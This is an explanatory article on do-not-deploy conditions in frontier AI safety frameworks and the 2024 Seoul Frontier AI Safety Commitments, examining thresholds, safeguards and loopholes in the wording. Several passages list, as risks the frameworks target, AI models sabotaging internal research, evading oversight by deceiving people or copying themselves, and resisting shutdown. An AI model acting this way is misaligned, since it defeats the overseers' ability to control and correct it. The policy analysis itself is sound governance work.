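# Do-not-deploy conditions in frontier AI safety frameworks and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

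## What a do-not-deploy condition is

A do-not-deploy condition is an AI developer's advance commitment not to release a model while a stated risk stays above a stated level. Developers include these conditions in their safety frameworks, the published documents that explain how they test their most capable models for severe risks and limit those risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the first such framework from a major developer, dealt with events severe enough to cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, addressed misinformation, bias and other everyday harms separately.

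In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies accepted a version of the rule in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, originated the idea of such policies.

A model here is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and retrain it, so these rules deal in large part with who might get a copy.

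### The four parts of a condition

Here is an invented rule, shorter than any real one:

> If tests show that a model could guide a person without laboratory training through making a known biological weapon, the company will not release it until specialists have tried for a month to get that guidance out of it and failed. The chief executive decides, on the advice of a safety committee, whether they have failed.

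The trigger is the test result. In this rule it is a capability threshold, which concerns what the model can do. A company can instead set a risk threshold, which concerns the combined likelihood and severity of the harm it expects. It must also choose which version of the model to test, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses may look harmless. In 2023, Anthropic disregarded refusals at this stage because anyone who stole the weights could almost certainly train the refusals away for less than 1 percent of the original training cost.

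The next part of the condition is the required safeguards, which a company can write as an activity or as a result. "Specialists will attack the model" is an activity, and a company keeps that promise whatever the specialists find. The invented rule requires a result, because the specialists have to fail. Anthropic also chose this stricter form when it committed not to deploy models at its third safety level until thorough red-teaming (deliberate attempts by experts to draw out harmful behaviour) found no risk of catastrophe.

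The consequence is that the model stays unreleased, and the decision-maker is the chief executive. Naming a decision-maker matters because tests give ambiguous results and someone has to interpret them. Under Anthropic's 2023 rules, if a model set off a warning test before the matching safeguards existed, the company had to pause training while it examined whether the test had been too strict. If it had been, the company could write new tests and resume training once the board had approved the change to the policy. This is sensible because early tests are crude, but it also means that the people who interpret the trigger can, within limits, change it.

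### Refusal, delay and the other outcomes

A company can keep a commitment not to release a model in several ways, usually by delaying the release. Under the 2023 frameworks, a model waits until its safeguards are ready, with no deadline for release. If the safeguards are never ready, the delay becomes a refusal. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) allowed for this possibility, noting that adequate protection for a model that could cause human extinction, for example, might require advances in basic science, and that a developer might have to commit to an indefinite pause.

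A restricted release gives only chosen users access to the model. Anthropic's policy permitted this in limited cases. Its example was biology capabilities that could help cancer research but could also do harm, which a small group of vetted researchers might use under close oversight. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) went a little further and counted restriction to trusted parties as a possible safeguard in itself. On that reading, a company can find a model too dangerous for the public, release it to selected customers the same week, and comply fully with the framework.

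Withdrawal applies to a model that has already been released. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) observed in *Deployment Corrections* that some catastrophic risks may emerge only once a model is in use, and proposed a range of responses that included emergency shutdown. Anthropic planned for a milder case, in which it learned that a released model was more capable than the tests had suggested. It would then stop supplying new customers and check existing uses for serious danger. It expected to withdraw a model entirely only rarely, because it had designed its tests to give early warning.

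A commitment to halt development is separate from a commitment not to deploy, as OpenAI's 2023 framework shows. OpenAI scored each risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. It would deploy a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower, but it would continue developing a model that scored high. In its December 2025 review, METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Six companies had both. Amazon, Naver and xAI had only the deployment rule, Magic and NVIDIA had only the development rule, and Cohere had neither.

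### Three kinds of deployment

External deployment makes a model available to people outside the company, usually through a website or an API (a connection that lets other firms' software send requests to the model). The weights stay on machines the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, fix a weakness or switch the service off. A rule for external deployment can therefore reasonably depend on whether the safeguards hold up against determined users.

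Internal deployment is use by the company's own staff and systems. A rule about public release does very little to address its risks, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) pointed out. A powerful model can cause harm before release. Someone may steal its weights, an employee may misuse it, or it may pursue aims that nobody gave it and sabotage the research it is supposed to help with. Testing before release makes more sense for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the buyer. METR recommended testing models for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use and monitoring that use. The problem has since become more pressing because developers increasingly use their best models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight, as *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes.

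The early frameworks differed on whether internal use counts as deployment. Anthropic's safeguards applied to any use of a model at the third safety level, inside or outside the company. OpenAI defined deployment as the various ways of releasing a technology "for external impact", so its deployment limit did not cover use by staff. A separate OpenAI rule called for tighter security and restricted access once a model's risk before safeguards reached high.

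The third case is open weights, where a developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. The developer can then no longer monitor the model's use or recall it, and users can strip out the refusals. A release rule for open weights therefore has to be based on what the model can do without its protections. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that it might be "difficult or impossible" for a model at its third level to pass the required tests if the company released the weights. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) classed open-sourcing as irreversible deployment and advised developers to release models in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones. It also said the benefits of open models, including for safety research, may sometimes outweigh the risks.

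The risk of simply having the model underlies all three. METR observed that a company can end the danger from public or internal use by stopping that use, but if it stops a training run, the weights could still be stolen. Release rules don't address that risk, so frameworks pair their deployment conditions with security rules.

### From METR's proposal to OpenAI's framework

The idea appeared in writing within about three months. METR, then called ARC Evals, had been advising several parties on what it called responsible scaling policies. "Scaling" is the field's word for making models more capable. Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals and the researcher Paul Christiano with the underlying approach. ARC Evals set out the general idea a week later. It wanted a policy to state five things: the limits beyond which further scaling would be unsafe, the protections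 needed up to those limits, the tests that would give warning, what the developer would do if protections fell behind, and how others could check that the developer had done as it said. In its bioweapons example, a developer that could not stop users from getting help with such a weapon would have to refrain from deploying the model, "including internally".

Anthropic built its version on AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed its current models at level 2, which covers early signs of dangerous ability. Level 3 began where access to a model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or where the model showed some ability to operate and copy itself unaided. Anthropic committed to pause scaling, delay deployment or both whenever its models outran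 its ability to meet the safety requirements of their level. It left level 4 undefined and promised to define it before training a level 3 model. (Anthropic has since replaced this text. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around risk reports and recommendations to the industry, with notes on the levels in an appendix.)

The British government took up the idea the following month, just before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November. Its document described nine processes for companies to consider. Many leading companies had already committed to six of them in July 2023, including testing, security and labelling AI-generated material. The six did not include "responsible capability scaling", under which the government suggested that developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, assess the risk that remained with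 the safeguards in place, and prepare to pause if the safeguards were missing. The government stressed that it was neither suggesting nor mandating any particular combination.

OpenAI's framework followed on 18 December. Its head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, told Axios, "We really need to have science" (*OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023). The framework tracked four categories of risk: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and a model's ability to act autonomously. An internal advisory group would make recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate would decide, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI used its own vocabulary, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* judged the structure similar to what ARC Evals had outlined.

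Some readers objected early to the name "responsible scaling policy" because it seemed to use the word "responsible" before anyone had earned it. The forum post *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* offered "Conditional Pause Commitments" as one alternative. ARC Evals amended its own page that October, after readers worried that it might seem to be offering voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation.

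### Why decide in advance

Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on if-then commitments, explains the reasoning behind them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development until they are. His example is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education, about $50,000, six months, and no special knowledge of weapons. The developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. If it cannot store the model that securely, it should neither deploy nor keep it.

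The main reason for settling this beforehand is that dangerous abilities may appear quickly, while good safeguards are slow to build. A developer that waits until a model is finished to ask what protection it needs will probably not have that protection. With a written threshold, it can estimate when it will get there and hire accordingly. Karnofsky's other reason is that people who disagree about how soon such abilities will arrive can accept the same rule today. Those who think the abilities are close will expect the commitment to take effect soon, while those who think them remote will expect to pay for little more than some testing. The UK government added that if a threshold consists of specific, testable observations, different observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met it.

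None of this shows that a written rule will stop a company from releasing a profitable model. Karnofsky himself doubted that voluntary promises would hold companies back for long when there was a great deal of money to be made. He regarded the early commitments as prototypes for regulation and thought they might need an escape clause in case less careful rivals pulled ahead.

He also granted that testing will probably never rule out a dangerous ability entirely, and that the approach suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. Another difficulty is that thresholds become outdated. The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a hypothetical rule from 2020 that would have stopped development once AI systems showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, and argues that systems have since done, or nearly done, everything on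 its list. Perhaps people in 2020 would have set the threshold in the wrong place. Or perhaps people get used to each new ability as it arrives, in which case a written threshold is useful because it was set before they got used to it.

### What could show whether the rule works

The Seoul commitments and the companies' frameworks show what each company promised and how much discretion it kept, but not what it did. Studies that grade the frameworks make it possible to compare companies, though only on what they wrote.

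Release decisions come closest to a direct test, because the company has to act when a model reaches a threshold, but they are hard to interpret. When a company releases a model, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it built adequate safeguards or read the trigger in its own favor. Decisions to withhold a model are even harder to assess. As METR complained, developers often build models in secret and announce them only on release, so a model that a company held back may leave no public trace.

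Revisions to the frameworks show whether companies keep a rule once it becomes burdensome. It is suspicious when a company loosens a threshold shortly before its next model would cross it. But the 2023 documents all said that they would change as knowledge improved, so a revision proves little apart from its direction and timing. Laws can show whether governments found the condition clear enough to enforce, and whether a company that breaks its own rule now faces a penalty.

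## What the Seoul commitments say and where their wording came from

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The document is about a page long, with a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three outcomes, and a few definitions at the end. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, has the full wording in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The do-not-deploy condition is the last sentence of paragraph IV and depends on the thresholds in paragraph II, which each company sets for itself.

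### The signatories

Nine of the first sixteen signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China.

MLex (2025) reported that four more companies had joined by 7 February 2025, just before the next summit, in Paris. They were the chip designer NVIDIA, the Californian start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. This raised the number of Chinese signatories from one to three.

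The Chinese developer DeepSeek is not among the signatories to the commitments. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a 2026 paper on how company thresholds differ, therefore slightly overstates their reach when it says that all the frontier AI companies adopted them.

### The eight paragraphs

The companies voluntarily agreed to follow the commitments and to show that they had done so by publishing a safety framework before the Paris summit.

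| Outcome | Paragraph | What the company agrees to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manage risks | I | Assess a model's risks across its life, including before deployment |
| | II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, and check whether a model has crossed them or is getting close |
| | III | Explain how it will choose and apply safeguards to keep risks within the thresholds |
| | IV | Set out what it will do when a model reaches a threshold, and hold the model back if safeguards cannot lower the risk enough |
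| | V | Keep investing in its ability to do all of this |
| 2. Be accountable | VI | Keep to paragraphs I to V, and assign the roles and resources to do so |
| 3. Be transparent | VII | Publish how it is carrying out the commitments, with exceptions |
| | VIII | Explain how, if at all, outsiders help assess its risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework |

The commitments apply only to frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The UK government used nearly the same definition in 2023, but with "today's most advanced models". Under the Seoul wording, whether a model is covered depends on what other developers have built. A model that can help someone make a weapon may drop out of the commitments when a competitor releases a better one, even though it is no safer than before.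 A signatory a year behind the leaders could release a model more capable than any that existed in May 2024 and argue that the commitments do not cover it.

### What counts as intolerable

Under paragraph II, a company sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The phrase does not specify who makes that judgement, but it falls to the company because the company sets the threshold. The commitments contain no list of intolerable outcomes and no figure for probability or loss. The company must publish its threshold, an explanation of how it arrived at it, and specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. A signatory would plainly be in breach if it published no threshold, but not if it set an absurdly high one, provided it explained itself and gave its examples.

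The people welcoming the commitments already had different harms in mind on the day of the announcement. In the UK Government's press release of 21 May, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Aidan Gomez of Cohere listed misinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns, while Beth Barnes of METR welcomed "red lines" beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous to public safety.

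Nine months later, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) still found no common definition or scale of intolerable risk. Its proposed definition covers severe harm to public safety and human rights, economic loss, inequality, and unwelcome changes to social norms. The paper argues that the companies focus on catastrophic misuse and neglect slower damage such as large-scale discrimination. A company could satisfy paragraph II with this definition or with one limited to biological weapons.

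The phrase "unless adequately mitigated" causes a different difficulty when a company defines its threshold as an ability. Suppose the threshold is the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen, and a new model crosses it. The company adds filters and monitoring. Paragraph II presents no problem, because it concerns what the risk would be without adequate safeguards, and there are now safeguards. But paragraph IV allows the company to proceed only if the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, is below the threshold, and the model underneath the filters is as able as before. The company has to judge instead whether its safeguards are good enough, and the commitments contain no measure of that.

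A threshold defined as a level of risk avoids this problem. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Safeguards lower that likelihood, so a company can check it against the same limit before and after applying them. The commitments permit both kinds of threshold, as well as thresholds based on safeguards or on the setting where people use the model. Companies have mostly started from capabilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), their frameworks commonly require a capability test before safeguards are applied, and afterwards either an analysis of residual risk or a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a stated use.

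The phrase "unless adequately mitigated" also makes the Seoul thresholds different from older red lines. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of intolerable AI risk to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit those weapons outright. Under the Seoul commitments, a company may build and sell a model that crosses a threshold if the safeguards are adequate.

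### Home governments and the requirement that a breach be assessable

Companies should define their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate". Input is much weaker than approval, and "as appropriate" leaves the company to decide whether to ask. A company that consulted nobody would have to explain why consultation was not appropriate, but it owes that explanation to no one in particular. A home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters, which is the United States for eleven of the twenty companies that eventually signed and China for three. The two governments that announced the commitments have no special role, except that South Korea is home to Naver and Samsung. The thresholds should also align with international agreements that the home government has joined.

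The last sentence of the commitments adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". This excludes a threshold such as "unreasonable danger", which nobody could test. In 2023 the UK government wanted different observers to be able to agree on whether a threshold had been breached, partly so that outsiders could verify the result. The Seoul wording does not specify who must be able to make the assessment, so a threshold that only the company's own staff can check seems to comply.

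*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that because companies' thresholds often cannot be compared or audited, a company can justify the speed of a release while claiming to satisfy much the same commitments as its competitors. If so, the least precise thresholds are also the easiest to comply with.

### What paragraph IV rules out

Paragraph IV requires companies to set out the processes they intend to follow if a model's risks meet or exceed a threshold. Under those processes, companies may develop and deploy the model further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". The do-not-deploy condition comes next and is stricter. "In the extreme", companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risk below the threshold.

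The words "only if they assess" make the company's own judgement the test. If a company examines its safeguards carelessly, concludes that they work, and releases a model that turns out to be dangerous, it has still done what paragraph IV requires, because it assessed the residual risk as below the threshold. It may have fallen short of paragraph I, under which risk assessments should consider how well the safeguards work. A company would breach paragraph IV only by making no assessment or by releasing a model it had assessed as above the threshold. Outsiders might notice a missing assessment, because companies usually publish something about their tests at release. They would probably learn that a company had ignored its assessment only from a leak, a legal case or an unusually frank report.

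"In the extreme" is ambiguous. If the phrase describes the risk, a company whose model has crossed a threshold could argue that the risk is serious but not extreme, so the condition does not apply yet. If it describes the response, it only means that not developing or deploying the model is the last resort, after delay and further safeguards have failed. The British press release uses "in the most extreme circumstances", which is closer to the first, more permissive reading. In the same release, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lead author of an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed a promise to halt models that "present extreme risks".

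A day later, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, spoke simply of "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models". Her version fits the text better, because a threshold already marks the point where a risk becomes intolerable. It would be strange if companies could run some intolerable risks because those risks were not extreme enough.

The remaining phrase, "if mitigations cannot be applied", depends heavily on the meaning of "cannot". A company whose safeguards will be ready in six months can apply them eventually, so the do-not-deploy condition does not yet apply. Until then, the requirement that residual risk stay below the threshold prevents deployment. The commitments set no time limit after which a delay counts as "cannot". A company could therefore withhold a model for years without ever stating that the condition applied. This does the public no harm,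 since the model stays unreleased, but the condition could work perfectly and leave no evidence that it had.

"Cannot" also leaves the question of cost open. A company can still apply a safeguard that makes a product too slow or too restricted to sell. On the plain meaning of the word, it must then either apply the safeguard or hold the model back, even if it loses revenue. A company could try to argue that an unaffordable safeguard is an impossible one, but the text does not say so.

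Safeguards are hardest to apply to open weights, yet the commitments have no specific rule for them. Paragraph III mentions security controls only for "unreleased model weights", which implies that companies may release others. At least two signatories intended to release weights. In the British press release, Najwa Aaraj of the Technology Innovation Institute described the institute as committed to open-sourcing its large language models, and Meta's Nick Clegg promoted the open release of Llama 3. The general condition in paragraph IV still applies to such releases. It rules out a release if the model's risk without safeguards is above the threshold and release would let users remove the safeguards.

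The commitments also leave "develop" and "deploy" undefined. A promise not to develop a dangerous model is hard to keep literally, because a company usually has to build a model before it can find out how dangerous it is. It can stop further training once warning signs appear, or decline to start because of a forecast, and paragraph I provides for risk assessment before and during training "as appropriate". In a 2023 paper, the UK government listed internal use as a small-scale form of deployment, a reading that the Seoul text neither confirms nor excludes. The government also told companies to prepare to reduce access to models already in use. The Seoul text doesn't mention withdrawal, although a rule against further deployment could cover it.

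*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls paragraph IV a strong pre-commitment that ensures preventing emergencies takes priority over commercial pressure to deploy. The commitment is strongly worded, but "ensures" overstates its effect, since the commitments set no penalty and give no outside body the power to hold up a release.

### Changing the rules and withholding the details

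The preamble allows the companies' approaches to "evolve in the future" because the science is still evolving, provided they publish updates with their reasons. This is sensible in a field whose tests are so immature. OpenAI's Anna Makanju praised this emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science in the press release.

The commitments allow the companies' approaches "(as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to meeting the three outcomes to evolve. Read narrowly, this lets a company change how it keeps the eight paragraphs, for example by replacing a test, moving a threshold or adding a category of risk. Read broadly, the paragraphs themselves are the approaches, and only the outcomes are fixed. The relevant outcome is that organisations "effectively identify, assess and manage risks", with no mention of refusing to deploy anything. A company that took the broad reading could drop the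 do-not-deploy condition, publish its reasons and claim that it was still honouring the commitments.

The text doesn't settle which reading is right, but the narrow one is more natural, because signatories would hardly call it a commitment if they could delete any part of it. The text is clearer that a company is in breach if it loosens a threshold without announcing the change. It is also clearer about the grounds for change. The preamble cites the state of the science and does not mention a rival moving ahead as a reason to loosen a threshold.

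The transparency rules in paragraph VII also have exceptions. A company need not publish information that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The exception for risk is easy to justify, because a full account of how testers got weapons advice out of a model would help people seeking to misuse it. The commercial exception requires the company to weigh its own interests against the public's. The company should still share the details it withholds with trusted actors such as its home government, though again only "as appropriate".

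Paragraph VIII requires companies to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in judging their risks and their compliance. A company can comply in full by stating publicly that no outsiders are involved.

### Which breaches would show

An outside reader could detect several failures by checking what a company has published. The company might have no published framework, or one that lacks thresholds, the examples that paragraph II calls for, or a process for a model that crosses a threshold. Outsiders may not be able to detect the most important failure, releasing a model that the company itself considers too dangerous, because the company may never publish that internal judgement.

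Like the voluntary commitments the White House obtained from AI companies in July 2023, the Seoul commitments give no one the job of checking whether companies carry them out. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) identified the lack of a monitoring mechanism as a basic flaw in the design of the White House commitments. Two years after they were made, it was still highly uncertain from public information what the companies had done. The Seoul commitments improve on them by requiring each company to publish a framework by a deadline, which gives outsiders a document to hold the company to.

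Even if every signatory complied, it would be hard to separate the effect of the commitments from what the companies would have done anyway. The study of the White House promises recommended for this reason that companies report what they had done differently because of their commitments. The problem also applies to Seoul, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published frameworks before they signed, and a cautious decision by one of them might have happened without the summit. The text is therefore better evidence of what companies were willing to promise in public than of how the promises affected their behavior.

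Opinion at the time divided along these lines. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, Jamie Moles of the security firm ExtraHop dismissed the agreement as "a classic case of empty promises" and complained of vague principles. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards and help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Bengio welcomed them but thought they would "obviously" need regulation alongside. Moles is right about the vagueness, but his complaint fits the preamble better than paragraph IV, which names a specific consequence but is vague about when it applies. Garfinkel's expectation requires only that companies write down enough for others to compare.

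### Earlier versions of the wording

Little in the commitments was new in May 2024. The preamble's list of current best practices, from red-teaming to using AI on the world's greatest challenges, follows the eight promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) in the same order and often in the same words. The Seoul item on red-teaming is narrower, concerning "severe and novel threats", while the White House version covered societal risks such as bias as well as weapons and hacking. Neither list contains a threshold or a rule against releasing a model.

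Those came from the UK government. In October 2023, its *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* described a system in which firms would set out in advance which risks they would monitor, whom they would notify, and at what level of dangerous capability they would slow or pause their work. A longer government paper published the same day proposed a process called responsible capability scaling, which already contained most of the elements of paragraphs II to IV.

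The Seoul commitments set a firmer consequence than the UK government's 2023 paper, published seven months earlier, but weaker outside checks. The 2023 paper suggested that companies "prepare to pause", while at Seoul they committed not to develop or deploy. The paper also had companies inform the authorities when a model met a threshold, and again before deployment, once they had applied safeguards and reassessed the risk. The Seoul commitments contain no duty to notify anyone at either point. Perhaps sixteen companies from several continents would not have accepted the condition with those duties attached, though the documents do not show how the drafting went.

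The company text published closest to the summit was Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, released days before. It set capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. One of the biosecurity levels is a model that could significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats. Google planned to run early-warning tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines a model's size with its training data, algorithms and computing power, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It would design the tests to trigger well before a model reached a Critical Capability Level.

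If a model set off these tests before its safeguards were ready, Google would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". The second "or" made a hold only one of the options. Google's example of an additional protocol was a more precise early-warning test, so under version 1.0 the company could respond to a triggered test by developing another test. This is defensible when the first test is meant to trigger early. Google also stated a stricter aim, which was not to deploy models that had reached a critical level unless appropriate safeguards were in place.

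Google had not yet decided what "appropriate" meant. It listed several levels of deployment safeguards but had not matched them to the critical levels. The highest level of safeguards would prevent users from accessing the dangerous capability at all, and Google described the technical means of doing this as an open research problem. If a model had needed this level of protection in 2024, that would have been a case of mitigations that "cannot be applied".

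The last sentence of paragraph IV is more demanding than this, because it offers no alternative to holding the model back. Google's framework is more useful on timing, because it includes a testing schedule and a safety margin, while paragraph II only requires companies to monitor how close a model is to a breach. The resemblance does not necessarily mean that anyone copied, since Google credited the British paper, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI with the broader discussion behind its framework, and the Seoul drafters could draw on the same material.

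The commitments also differ from OpenAI's December 2023 framework, which let the company keep developing a model it considered too risky to deploy. The Seoul condition covers both development and deployment. OpenAI could still reconcile the two documents, because paragraph II does not prevent a company from setting a higher threshold for stopping development than for refusing release.

### The governments' thresholds

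On 22 May, the day after the companies' announcement, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union made a parallel promise in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and aimed to have proposals ready for consideration before the Paris summit.

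They gave two examples of abilities that could pose severe risks. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors make, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The companies' text, by contrast, names no specific danger in connection with its thresholds.

In the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Donelan said companies would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work out where risks become severe. The countries had the easier task. A severe risk is not necessarily an intolerable one, and companies were left to decide where severe risks become intolerable. Press coverage obscured this division. Infosecurity Magazine wrote of "specific agreed-upon thresholds" and of thresholds to be decided in France,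 but the companies had not agreed on a common threshold or promised to do so.

The companies' frameworks and the governments' proposals were both due by the Paris summit, so the companies had to choose their thresholds without knowing where their governments would put theirs. China is the only home country of a signatory that is not among the 27 countries in the statement, although it took part in the Seoul discussions and is home to three of the eventual signatories.

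In Paris in February 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD brought experts together to discuss thresholds. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, they disagreed mainly about whether anyone could set a figure for AI like the one in American aviation rules, which limit the probability of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight-hour. Some participants doubted it because AI systems keep changing, have many uses and have few past accidents to learn from. Others replied that nuclear power had also been new when people first discussed its thresholds. That reply answers the point about novelty but not the one about general-purpose use, because a reactor does one thing and its designers can list most of the ways it might fail.

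The session ended with open questions, including what actions should follow "if thresholds are crossed". Sixteen companies were supposed to have answered that question in the Seoul commitments nine months earlier.

In January 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that nobody had published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds, and that the need the ministers had identified at Seoul remained. Governments met again in New Delhi the next month but did not give companies a common scale, and in July *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* still described thresholds as too different to compare. Outside government, signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines are now also pressing for shared limits, with clear and verifiable thresholds for risks that are unacceptable everywhere.

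## How the thresholds are defined and measured

Companies define thresholds in four main ways. They can describe a dangerous ability, describe a catastrophe and ask whether the model would contribute to it, set a maximum level of expected harm, or set a maximum test score. Most frameworks combine a written description with tests that serve as a proxy for it. A company can dispute whether a model meets a description far more easily than whether it exceeds a score, but a precise score may have little to do with the danger.

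The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) uses the term "enabling capability threshold" for the capability level that a model reaches before safeguards are applied. The term distinguishes this threshold from the later test of whether the model is acceptable with safeguards in place. The forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

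### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the automation of AI research. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or when it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat through connected equipment without human involvement. In general, a High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing means, while a Critical one creates an unprecedented means of causing it. OpenAI defines severe harm roughly as Anthropic did in 2023, but counts grave injuries as well as deaths.

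In version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, Google sets its Critical Capability Levels by identifying the main ways a model could lead to a severe outcome, then the smallest set of abilities each would require. A model without those abilities shouldn't be able to contribute much, so Google accepts the severe risk from it without special safeguards. This reasoning is sound as long as Google has found all the important ways to cause the harm, but an attacker who thinks of another may need less help from a model.

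The main weakness of capability thresholds is their vague wording. Two careful testers could disagree about whether help was "meaningful". OpenAI's High threshold for AI research is a model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", so someone has to decide how good such an engineer is. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cyberattack vague too. It also objects that this threshold requires a model to automate attacks or the discovery of flaws, when AI might make human hackers far more dangerous before it automates either.

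A more precisely worded threshold can take longer to confirm. One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical in AI research is a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anyone with the company's records could check this, but only months after the acceleration began. OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which is vague. These definitions may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

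### Outcome thresholds

An outcome threshold is defined by how much a model would contribute to a particular catastrophe. In version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, one catastrophic outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill. Meta then describes a threat scenario in which a small group gains enough scientific ability to carry out complex laboratory work. For this to happen, the model would need abilities such as doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant specialty and skill at explaining technical material to non-experts. Meta tests for those abilities and rates the model High if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to the scenario. Meta defends this approach by arguing that the catastrophes worth preventing change less than what models can do.

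Attributing a catastrophe to a model is difficult. Meta acknowledges that the path to a catastrophe is often extremely complex and involves much besides the model, yet it does not quantify "substantially". The phrase "uniquely enable", which Meta uses in one definition of its Critical rating, is even harder to apply. Under a strict reading, if two companies' models can each make an attack possible, neither model uniquely enables it.

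Meta's definition of Critical also requires that safeguards cannot deal with the risk in the planned deployment. But Meta says its ratings measure risk before safeguards, so its assessors would have to judge the safeguards to reach a rating that is supposed to exclude them.

Meta and OpenAI both limit which harms can have a threshold. Meta requires a harm to be plausible, catastrophic, newly possible, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI has similar criteria and also requires that it can measure the ability involved. This is practical, but a severe danger can lack a threshold because nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI puts some such abilities, including a model's ability to survive and copy itself while resisting shutdown, in a separate research category.

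### Test scores

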